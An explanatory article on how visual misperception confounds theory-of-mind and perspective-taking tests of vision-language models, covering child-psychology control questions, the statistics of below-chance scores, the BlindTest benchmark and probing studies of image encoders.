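# Failing to see or failing to reason: visual confounds in theory-of-mind tests of vision-language models

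## Theory-of-mind tests that use pictures, and what can go wrong in them

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test such models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know, believe, want or intend. Many of the tests adapt experiments that psychologists first ran with children. The model gets a picture with a person in it and a question about what that person can see or is about to do. Models often fail these tests, but the failures are hard to interpret because a model that misreads the picture may give the same wrong answer as one that reasons badly about the person.

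Suppose a picture shows a numeral lying flat on a table. It looks like a 6 from the camera's side and a 9 to a person standing on the far side. When asked what the person sees, the model answers "6". Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, using overhead pictures of a person in a room with a symbol on the floor. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, named the symbol as the person would see it in 82% of cases when the person's view differed from the camera's by less than 45 degrees, but in 7% when the two views were nearly opposite.

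A model may answer wrongly because it cannot take another viewer's perspective, but it may also have misread the numeral or missed that the figure stands opposite. It may also have interpreted the question differently from the person who wrote it. Many people would say that a man looking down at a 6 on a table is looking at a 6, even if it looks like a 9 from his side. Sometimes the error is in the picture or the answer key.

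### How a picture becomes an answer

In a common design for vision-language models, a neural network called an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection, often a much smaller network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Designs differ, and the makers of commercial models publish little about theirs.

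Information can be lost at several points on this path. If the encoder's numbers do not distinguish a 6 from a 9, no later reasoning can recover the difference. Even if they do, the language model may fail to use that information, which is called a readout failure. Either problem can lead to a perception failure, in which the model answers wrongly because it did not get the needed facts from the image. In a reasoning failure, the model gets those facts correctly but still answers wrongly. Someone who sees only the final text cannot tell whether perception or reasoning failed.

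Written tests mostly avoid the problem because a story can state that Elsa saw the cat, to use an example from Prunty and colleagues. A picture shows Elsa's eyes and a cat with nothing blocking the line between them, and the model has to infer that she sees it.

### Theory of mind and the two levels of perspective taking

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978. Leslie (1994) describes it as the ability to predict, explain and interpret what agents do in terms of their mental states. Researchers disagree about what it takes to have one. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the dispute over AI systems to two standards. Some people ask only whether a model gives the same answers as humans, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A picture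 test scores answers, so it directly addresses the first, weaker standard, but a model can still pass or fail for reasons the test's designers did not intend.

Most picture tests draw on one part of theory of mind, visual perspective taking. John Flavell and colleagues divided it into two levels in experiments with three-year-olds published in 1981. Level 1 is judging what another person can see. Level 2 is judging how an object that both people can see looks from the other person's position.

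For Level 1, Flavell's group used a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. *The eyes know it*, a study of toddlers that reused the procedure, describes how the experimenter has the child name the animal on each side, then holds the card upright between them and asks, "What animal can I see on my side?" For Level 2, the experimenter lays a drawing of a turtle on the table between them and asks the child whether it looks upright or upside down from the other side. According to *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the three-year-olds answered the Level 1 questions correctly but did much worse on the turtle. The numeral on the table is a Level 2 problem, though asking whether the figure can see it at all would make it Level 1.

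Young children who misjudge how the turtle looks from the experimenter's side still describe it correctly from their own. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* reports that they say the turtle is standing on its feet when its feet point towards them, and lying on its back once someone turns the drawing round. So they can see which way up the turtle is, and they have the words for it. Without this evidence, their mistake about the experimenter's view would be much harder to interpret.

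### The Director Task

In another test that researchers have applied to models, the participant must act on what someone else can see. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated two people on opposite sides of an upright 4 × 4 grid of slots containing objects. One person, the director, told the other, the participant, which objects to move and where. The director was an assistant with a script, but the participants thought he was another volunteer. Some slots had a barrier on the director's side, so the participant could see objects that the director could not.

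In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the larger two. When the director asked for "the small candle", he must have meant the smaller of the two he could see, but the candle hidden from him was the smallest one the participant could see, so it fit the description better. The 20 adults in the first experiment reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials and moved it in 17%. Nobody reached for the hidden object when the experimenters replaced the candle with a toy monkey, so carelessness about which slots were blocked does not by itself explain the reaches.

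Keysar and colleagues worried that some participants had not noticed what was hidden, so in a second experiment they had 40 adults put the objects into the blocked slots themselves. The adults still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. They understood the scene and knew what the director could not see, so their mistakes were in using that knowledge.

### Five steps and one wrong answer

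A picture test of perspective taking requires the test-taker to do at least five things: see the objects, see where the other person is and which way that person faces, understand the question, work out the other person's view, and answer from that view. In the example of the numeral on the table, an error in any of these steps can produce the answer "6".

| Step | What goes wrong | Why the answer is "6" |
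|---|---|---|
| See the objects | The model reads the 6 as a 9 | It correctly turns the 9 round |
| See the other person's place and facing | The model puts the figure on the camera's side | From that side the numeral is a 6 |
| Grasp the question | The model takes it to ask which numeral is on the table | The numeral in the image is a 6 |
| Work out the other's view | The model has the scene right but does not turn the numeral round | The numeral keeps its form in the image |
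| Answer from that view | The model arrives at 9, but the camera's view prevails in the answer | As with the adults who reached for the hidden candle |

In the first row, the perspective taking has no errors. Conversely, a model that misreads the 6 as a 9 and ignores the figure will answer "9" and get full marks.

A model that confuses the two numerals at random should err in both directions, whereas the other four slips all produce an egocentric error, an answer that is right from the camera's view and wrong from the other viewer's. If more trials produce a long run of egocentric errors, random misreading becomes an unlikely explanation, but the trials don't distinguish between the other four. Many models make egocentric errors so often that they score below chance, as *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports for a test with symbols on a card.

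A visual confound is anything a test requires the test-taker to see that can lower a score meant to measure reasoning. Reading a numeral is a clear example. Seeing which way a person faces is closer to the ability being tested, but it is also a confound, because someone who is told where the figure stands and which way it faces can still succeed or fail at working out that the figure sees a 9.

*Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024), an early study of GPT-4o, illustrates how hard it is to separate failures to see from failures to reason. It showed the model a human figure and a cube from eight angles and asked, in one of three tasks, whether the character on the cube was a 6 or a 9 (or an M or a W) from the person's perspective. Accuracy dropped once the figure's view and the camera's differed by about 90 degrees. At 90 and 135 degrees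 the model leaned towards "6" and "W" whatever the right answer was, which looks like a default under uncertainty. But when the model could answer freely, it often replied "0" or "E" at around 90 degrees, which is roughly how a 6 or an M looks on its side in the image. The fixed options had concealed this. An answer of "0" suggests that the model failed at two steps, by reporting the image instead of the person's view and by not recognising a 6 on its side.

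In another task, Leonard and colleagues asked whether the cube was to the person's left or right. They tried a prompt that told the model to find which way the person is looking, find the cube's side in the image, and swap left and right if the person faces the camera. Accuracy rose sharply for figures directly opposite the camera. The picture had not changed, so on the trials that the prompt corrected, the encoder must already have captured the information the model needed, and the original mistakes were failures of readout or reasoning. The prompt did not help at angles between 90 and 180 degrees, so the errors there could still be failures of encoding, readout or reasoning.

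Their pictures also had a defect that better reasoning would not fix. In a task about whether the cube was in front of or behind the person, GPT-4o did badly on images taken from directly behind the person, probably because the person's body blocked one of the objects.

### Control questions, for children and for models

Child psychologists long ago dealt with the same difficulty by asking more than one question. The best-known example is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Most children answer correctly by about age four, while younger children tend to say the box.

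The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, explain that these reality and memory questions guard against lucky passes, since a child who says "basket" should also know that the marble is now in the box. The questions are just as useful for interpreting failures. A child who says "box" and cannot remember that the marble started in the basket may have lost track of the story, so the wrong answer is weak evidence about the child's grasp of belief. If the child answers both control questions correctly and still says "box", there is much stronger evidence of a failure to reason about Sally's belief.

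Control questions can also show that wrong answers may not come from a failure of perspective taking. *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children* (Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2012) reports a pilot study in which 27 three-year-olds looked at a picture of a blue dog while an adult opposite saw it through a yellow filter, which made it look green. All the children had first picked out colour samples by name, so they knew the words. Sixteen correctly said that the adult saw the dog as green, close to what guessing would give, but only 14 correctly said that they themselves saw it as blue. If the researchers had asked only about the adult, the result would have looked like an ordinary failure of perspective taking. Moll and colleagues thought that many children had probably adopted the adult's name for the picture, because the same adult had called it "the green one"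 in an experiment just before.

A test that shows a numeral on a table can include controls in its pictures. In *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults*, Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2011) tested 80 children aged 6 to 11 and 20 adults. The pictures showed a cartoon figure behind a table, with a 0, 6, 8 or 9 either on the table or on the wall. A 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down, and a numeral on the wall looks the same to the figure and the participant, so their views conflict only for a 6 or a 9 on the table. Participants took longer to judge what the figure saw when the numeral was on the table than when it was on the wall, even for a 0 or an 8, so part of the delay did not come from conflicting views. The delay was larger for a 6 or a 9 because the views conflicted.

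The same pictures would help narrow down the cause of a model's errors. A model that confuses 6 with 9 should make mistakes when the numeral is on the wall as well as when it is on the table. A model that fails only with a 6 or a 9 on the table can evidently read upright numerals, but it may still be mistaken about where the person is standing. A further question, such as which wall the person is facing, would check for that.

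Experimenters can usually assume that adults see what a picture shows, but they can't assume this of models, which may misjudge simple shapes even when they handle long documents with ease. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a system can have the competence a test is meant to measure and still perform badly because something else in the task got in the way. Which demands count as trivial depends on the system. In their example, models had to continue a pattern of letters in a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and some researchers concluded that they could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without a programming tool.

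On its own, this argument could excuse any failure, but researchers can use control questions to measure whether it applies. Prunty and colleagues ran controls on abilities they describe as "typically assumed in humans" and found that the models named symbols accurately but had trouble telling which way the person faced. The models had struggled so much with this in piloting that the researchers added an arrow along the person's line of sight.

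A fair comparison between people and models also depends on how each is prepared. Keysar's participants swapped roles with the director for a practice trial. *Perspective Taking and Memory for Self- and Town-Related Information* used another version of the task, in which each participant first had to point out one object that only they could see and one that the director could see too. Models often get a picture and a prompt with no practice. Millière and Rathkopf cite a grammar test on which people who had received training and feedback outscored language models. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better.

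Asking a control question can change how the subject answers the test question. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports that models picked the hidden block more often after being asked which blocks the director could see. Moll and colleagues varied the order of their two questions from child to child to catch such effects. With a model, it is simpler to ask the control question in a separate conversation. But a correct answer there shows only that the model can read the picture when asked about the picture. It may still fail to use the same facts when asked about the person.

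## What a score at, above or below chance can show

When a picture test has no control questions, researchers have to interpret the score itself. They usually compare it with chance level, the average score from picking answers at random, which is 25% when each question offers four answers. A model that got nothing useful from the pictures should score about 25%, so a score far below that needs another explanation.

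Psychiatrists have used the same idea to catch people who pretend not to know something. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten wrong in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so he must have known which set was worth more.

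People also score below chance without pretending. Three-year-olds in *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* averaged 8% on false-belief tasks similar to the Sally-Anne test, where guessing would give 50%. Children of that age usually say where the object really is, so they have evidently followed that part of the story.

### The below-chance argument

Applied to a vision-language model, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

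1. A model that cannot get the needed facts from the picture has to guess, so it scores near chance.
2. If a model reliably scores below chance, something in the questions must be steering it to a wrong answer.
3. If that wrong answer is the camera's view, the model must have read the display.
4. So the model failed at perspective taking, not at seeing.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* makes much the same argument about 103 models, over 90% of which scored below chance. Each question offered the right answer, the string as seen from the camera, a lookalike and an unrelated string. The paper argues that if the models had tried to rotate the string but misread it, they would have picked the lookalike more often.

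The suspect in the coin test had to recognise the right answer to avoid it, but a model that answers from its own view only has to know what is on the card. Its low score is therefore no evidence that it has worked out what the other person sees.

### Mixing guesses with own-view answers

Suppose each question has k answers to choose from. A model gives the own-view answer on a share s of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. It gets none of the own-view questions right and one in k of the others, so

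expected score = (1 − s) / k

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four answer choices each, the model should get 25 right if it always guesses (s = 0), 12.5 if it answers half the questions from its own view (s = 0.5), and none if it always answers from its own view (s = 1). As s rises, more of the wrong answers match the model's own view. The last row of the table adds a model that never guesses.

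| How the model answers 100 questions | Right answer | Own view | Each of the other two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Own view on half, guesses on half | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Own view every time | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Own view on 75, correct perspective taking on 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

These are averages, and a model that guesses can score above or below them by luck. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of a right answer and n is the number of questions. For a guesser on this test, it is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. A guesser will get 17 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so a score that low is fairly good evidence that the model was not guessing evenly.

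A model that answers half the questions from its own view will get 17 or fewer right more than nine times in ten. If it does so on only a quarter of the questions, its expected score is 18.75 and it will get 17 or fewer right only a little over a third of the time, so the test would usually miss a bias of that size.

### Small tests and repeated questions

Luck matters more on shorter tests. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives the probabilities for hearing tests in which patients pick the word they heard from a short list. With 20 questions and four options each, a guesser gets none right 0.3% of the time, one right 2.1% and two right 6.7%. A guesser therefore gets two or fewer right about 9% of the time, so only a score of 0 or 1 would be convincingly below chance.

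Researchers can make a test longer by repeating each question with the answers in a different order. This guards against a model that favours, say, answer A, but it adds less information than new questions would. Suppose the 100 questions are 25 cards, each shown four times. If a model has trouble with a card, it will probably have the same trouble all four times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent, and recommends averaging them first and computing the standard error from the averages. Related questions cause a similar problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one computed by treating the questions as independent.

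When a model answers each card m times, the variance of its score grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where ρ measures how alike the answers to the same card are. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, quotes this formula from survey statistics. If a model answers 25 cards four times each and is always right or always wrong on a given card, ρ is 1 and the factor is 4. Its 100 answers then count as only 25 independent ones, and the standard error at chance doubles to 8.7 points. A score of 12% on 100 different cards would be clear evidence against guessing, but a guesser gets 3 or fewer of 25 cards right almost 10% of the time. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* used 28 cards in 12 answer orders each, so its 336 questions per model count as somewhere between 28 and 336 independent ones, depending on how consistently the model answered each card.

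The usual error bars also fail at the very low scores that matter here. They use the observed score in place of p, so a model that gets nothing right has a standard error of zero, as if its true ability were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that such error bars were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works at 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 16% for no right answers out of 20, and from 0 to about 4% for none out of 100.

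### Uneven guessing

A sound statistical test can show that a model was not guessing evenly, but a model that cannot see the picture may also guess unevenly. Exam designers have seen this in students. *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (Han, 2012) reports Frederic Lord's 1974 observation that weak students often score below chance, probably because attractive wrong answers draw them in. *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility* (Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott, 2014) says that effective wrong answers should attract weaker students and those with misconceptions.

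Han's example is a question about how many prime numbers there are below 20, with the options 7, 8, 9, 18 and "none of the above". The right answer is 8. A student who wrongly believes that 1 is a prime counts nine and picks 9. A student who has never heard of primes guesses and has a one in five chance of being right, so on this question the student who knows more does worse. If the options are instead 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the student who counted nine can rule out the other options and pick 8.

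In Han's example, the wrong answer comes from partial knowledge, which fits the below-chance argument. But a test-taker with no knowledge can also favour some options. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, use a statistical model of exams in which students who don't know the answer find some options more plausible than others. Suppose a vision-language model gets nothing from the pictures and picks the right answer only 10% of the time, because the other options look more plausible. Applying the formula above would wrongly suggest that it answered 60% of the questions from its own view.

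This could easily happen on a perspective-taking test. One card in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* reads "nod", and the right answer is "pou". A model that saw no card might prefer "nod" because it is a word, and shuffling the order of the answers would not remove that preference. Models can also give a familiar answer instead of reporting what is in the picture, as when they are asked to count overlapping circles and say "five", the number in the Olympic logo.

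### Reading the card without seeing the person

If uneven guessing can be ruled out, a model that consistently picks the camera's view, even on cards with meaningless strings, and almost never picks the lookalikes has almost certainly read the cards. But the task also requires the model to see where the other person is, and its answers contain no evidence that it did.

A model could read every card and reason perfectly about perspective, but notice that the figure is on the far side of the table in only 10 of 100 pictures. In the other 90, it would place the figure beside the camera, correctly work out what someone there would see, and answer with the camera's view. It would get 10 answers right. A second model could see where the figure is in every picture but work out its view in only 10, and give the camera's view in the rest. The two models would have the same score and make the same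 errors, so even a full count of the wrong answers would not distinguish them.

The same applies to the Director Task. A model that sees all three candles but misses the barrier in front of the smallest will choose that candle every time, even if it would never choose an object it knew to be hidden from the director. A model can read one part of a picture and miss another, but the below-chance argument depends on the assumption that it reads either all of the display or none of it.

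### A different question or a wrong key

A test-taker who sees everything and reasons well can also score far below chance by taking the question to mean something else. Steffens and colleagues list misunderstanding the task, faulty equipment and deliberate errors among the possible causes when a patient gets no answers right.

In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, for example, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) told children aged 4 to 7 a story in which a cat watches someone move a flower from one box to another. The cat then leaves and comes back, and the experimenter asks where it will look first. The answer should be easy, because the cat saw the move. Yet children who had just passed a false-belief task got only 20% of these questions right, where guessing would give 50%. They usually chose the box the cat knew was empty.

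Schidelko and Rakoczy think the question was so easy that the children suspected a catch, since people normally ask where someone will look only if that person might be mistaken. In another version, a cow missed the move and the experimenter asked about both animals, so there was a reason to ask. Children then scored above chance on the question about the cat.

According to a rival account associated with the psychologist William Fabricius, children under about six do not yet understand belief and follow a simpler rule, that someone who can't see an object will look for it in the wrong place. The cat can't see into the boxes when it comes back, so a child following this rule would expect it to look in the wrong one. Schidelko and Rakoczy argue that the rule cannot explain the success with the cow. The dispute continued in 2026, when *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind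 Development* replied to a critique by Fabricius. Both accounts predict the score of 20%, so the researchers could only test them against each other by changing the story and the question.

Wording can matter as much for models. According to *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, nine models averaged 12.0% correct moves on an earlier version of the Director Task, but 59.3% when they were asked beforehand which blocks the director could see.

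An error in the answer key can have the same effect. Suppose the question is whether a cube is to a person's left or right, the person faces the camera, and the test's author has mistakenly marked the answers from the camera's viewpoint. A model that takes the person's perspective every time will then score zero, while one that ignores the person will get full marks.

### Why a score at chance is the least informative

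A score far below chance rules out uniform guessing, but a score at chance doesn't rule out perspective taking. The model in the last row of the table takes the other person's perspective correctly on 25 questions and answers the other 75 from its own view. It scores exactly 25%, the same as a model that sees nothing. With k options per question, and leaving guesses aside, a model scores at chance whenever it gives k − 1 own-view answers for every right one. With two options, that means one own-view answer for every right one.

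A model that always picks answer A scores exactly 25%, which is chance level, if A, B, C and D are each the right answer equally often. It may have seen the picture correctly and failed only to answer in the required form.

Some people aim for a chance score. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in earlier studies nearly half of those told to fake a memory loss or other deficit mixed right and wrong answers to look like guessers. They studied 73 students who did this while pretending to be red-green colour-blind. On each of 100 trials, the students saw a red square and a green square and had to pick the green one. In the standard version of the test, their totals looked like those of simulated guessers. The order of their answers was more revealing, because people who try to answer randomly switch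 between right and wrong too often.

Two models with the same total score can differ in which questions they get right and which wrong answers they choose. Checking for these differences is useful even when nobody suspects a model of faking. If a model scores 25% overall but gets every question right when the figure sits beside the camera and every question wrong when the figure sits opposite it, the model is not guessing.

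### Above chance by a shortcut

A score above chance shows that the model used some relevant information, but not necessarily information about the other person. Suppose a card shows a 6 and the options are 6, 9, 2 and 4, so that chance is 25%. A model that reads the card and knows what a 6 looks like upside down can rule out 2 and 4. If it then picks between 6 and 9 at random, it scores 50% without considering where anyone is sitting. For a model that can read the cards, 50% is therefore a better baseline than 25%. A score of 35% would be above chance but would still suggest that the model favours the camera's view.

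If the figure always sits opposite the camera, a model can do even better by always turning the symbol upside down. Prunty and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models did well when the person's view matched the camera's or was directly opposite, but failed at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think the models were probably using a similar shortcut, swapping left and right, or 6 and 9, without working out the person's view. A test with only opposite views would not have revealed this.

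Hu and colleagues give an example from written tests. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because that is where forks usually are.

Adding answer options to a test can expose a shortcut that produces high scores. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, tested 85 children aged four and five on false-belief stories. With two boxes, the four-year-olds did well. In a version with three, Anna watches her father put chocolate in a blue box and then move it to a red one. She leaves, and he moves it to a white box. Anna should look in the red box, but only 29% of the four-year-olds said so, while 63% chose the blue box and 7% the white. Many may have reasoned only that Anna missed the last move, so she would look in a wrong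 place. This rule always gives the right answer with two boxes, because there is only one wrong place to look.

The rule does not explain why, when the story was about the unexpected contents of a box, 41% of the four-year-olds chose what was really inside, an answer the rule excludes. The interpretation of the 29% score also depends on what counts as chance. Pesch and colleagues compared all their scores with 50%, since a child either passes or fails, but a child who picks one of three boxes at random is right only a third of the time. The 29% score is well below 50% but close to a third.

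### Data that would settle the objections

Testers already have some of the data they need. They can report how often the model chose each option on each question, grouping repeated versions of the same question. This would distinguish guessing evenly among the options from a mixture of correct answers and answers based on the model's own view.

To check for uneven guessing, researchers can ask the same questions with a blank card in the picture, or with no picture. If the model still chooses the strings that would have been on the cards, choosing them is no evidence that it can read the cards. If its choices spread across the options, the original preference came from the picture.

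Testers can check whether the model sees the other person by asking separately where the person is and which way they face. Suppose it answers correctly for 95 of 100 pictures but gives the camera's view for 75 of the same pictures when asked for the person's view. If it sees equally well in both tasks, failing to see the person can explain at most 5 of those 75 errors. Testers can also state the person's position in the prompt. If the errors then disappear, the model could take the perspective once it had the facts. To catch shortcuts, testers can add pictures in which the person sits beside the camera or at an angle.

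If the dispute is about what a question means, testers can reword the question to ask clearly how the symbol looks from the person's seat. They should also give the original questions to adults who have not seen the answer key. If most adults choose an answer that the key marks as wrong, testers should check the key before counting that answer as a model error.

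## Simple shapes and patterns: the BlindTest study and later tests of basic seeing

A model that misreads simple pictures can fail questions about people even if it reasons about people well. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues tested how well models see plain shapes. Their benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks with lines, circles, squares and letters that they considered easy enough for a five-year-old. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not measure this.

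Newer models do much better on the same pictures. The study is still useful because the researchers also investigated why the models failed, and their methods would work for pictures of people too.

### The seven tasks

A computer program drew the images, so the researchers could change the size of a picture, the thickness of its lines or the distance between its shapes while keeping the rest the same. They asked each question in two wordings. They did not use ordinary eye charts, because the charts might have been in the models' training data and GPT-4o already read them well. Eye charts also show separate symbols, and the researchers expected models to have trouble when shapes touch, cross or sit close together.

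| Task | Chance | Average of the four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0 to 2) | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |
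| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations (1 to 3) | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |

The circles and pentagons are two versions of one task. In the letter task, the models could read the word and recognise a red circle on its own, but when the circle surrounded one letter, they often named an adjacent letter instead. In the grid task, they averaged 34% accuracy on empty grids and did far better when every cell contained a word. GPT-4o, for example, went from 26% to 53%.

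### Lines, circles and pentagons

In the line task, each picture shows two coloured lines on a white background. Each line consists of two straight segments joining a left, a middle and a right point. The program picked the heights of the points at random from an invisible 12 × 12 grid and kept pictures in which the lines crossed zero, one or two times. GPT-4o counted the crossings correctly 41.6% of the time, eight points above chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4% of the time. All four models tended to do worse when the lines ran closer together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 91% on a standard test of reading charts, so a model can apparently describe what a chart shows and still miss where two of its lines cross.

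The circle task used two filled circles of equal size, placed at 16 distances ranging from an overlap of a quarter of a diameter to a gap of half a diameter. The models made most of their mistakes when the circles just touched or nearly did, though GPT-4o made some even at the widest gap. A few of these errors may come from the wording. The researchers treated "touching" and "overlapping" as equivalent, but many people would say that two circles that meet at a single point touch without overlapping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% with "touching" and 86% with "overlapping". But the circles meet at a single point at only one of the 16 distances, so the wording can't explain GPT-4o's score of 76%.

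For the counting task, the program drew between five and nine overlapping circles in two rows, like the Olympic logo. All four models counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time. With six circles, accuracy fell almost to zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. The researchers think the models were biased towards the logo, since wrong answers of "five" were much less common with pentagons.

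Gemini scored 20.25% overall on the circles, almost exactly chance, although it was not guessing. Each number from five to nine was equally common, so a model that answers "five" for every picture scores 20%.

### What changed when the shapes moved apart

A low score on such a test could mean that the models did not understand the questions or could not count to nine. To check, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues kept the questions the same and moved the shapes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. The older Claude 3 Sonnet, which had almost always miscounted the overlapping pentagons, improved by 91 points. These models understood the question and could count, so the overlap must have caused most of their errors.

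The result for letters was similar but weaker. With three spaces between neighbouring letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled one 95% of the time. In its 40 mistakes, it named a neighbouring letter 12 times, took the red circle for part of the letter 13 times (for example, reading a circled "a" as "@"), and said "g" for "q" 15 times.

The extra space did not consistently help Gemini 1.5 Pro count. It still struggled with more than six shapes, which fits the idea that it was answering from memory of the logo. So the same wrong count can come from crowding in one model and from a familiar image in another.

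More reasoning before the answer did not help at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, averaged 71.6% on BlindTest, and the ordinary version averaged 72.8%.

### Missing information or failed readout

Moving the shapes apart shows that crowding matters, but not whether the image encoder failed to capture the narrow gaps or the language model failed to use that information. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the encoder's output by a weight, adds up the results and picks an answer from the total. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the encoder unchanged. The probe can do little complex processing of its own, so if it answers correctly on new pictures, the information must have been accessible in the encoder's output.

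Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the line and circle tasks for two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion). For the circles, they used 8,880 pictures for training and another 1,110 for the final test. The probes scored at least 99.47% on both tasks and did as well on the output of the projection. The models themselves answered only 33% and 38% of the line questions correctly (chance is 33%) and 73% and 84% of the circle questions, so the failures in these two models were readout failures.

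The probes had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models had no such training. Their success shows that the information was available, but not that the language model had learned to use it. The researchers also did not probe the four commercial models, whose encoders are not public. They argue that if even the smallest models keep the information, larger ones probably do too. A comparison of two versions of LLaVA-OneVision with the same encoder also suggests that the failures come from the language model. The version with 72 billion parameters named circled letters and counted well-spaced shapes far better than the one with 0.5 billion.

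In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with whole models on six visual tasks, mostly without training a probe. One task was to decide which of four points in a photo, labelled A to D, matches a point marked in another photo of the same scene. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they chose the candidate whose numbers in the encoder were most similar to those for the marked point. They then put the same question to a vision-language model built on that encoder, and asked it again with a blank picture. The table gives their results for an encoder called DINOv2.

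| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photos of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
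| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On several tasks the model did no better with the picture than without it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the whole model also has to find the labels in the picture and connect them with the question. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for where performance broke down. Their method still gave good answers when applied to the numbers inside the projection and in most layers of the language model, so the information had not been lost. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. When they trained one part at a time, with the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projection.

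A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that the correct count and the count the model gives are largely separate patterns in its internal numbers. Strengthening the pattern for the correct count improved accuracy, while random changes reduced it, so the model's answer does depend on that pattern to some degree. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that highlighting the parts of the picture that the model's deeper layers already attended to also improved accuracy in several families of models, without further training. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports a similar gap for spatial direction, which the encoders retain but the models' scores do not reflect.

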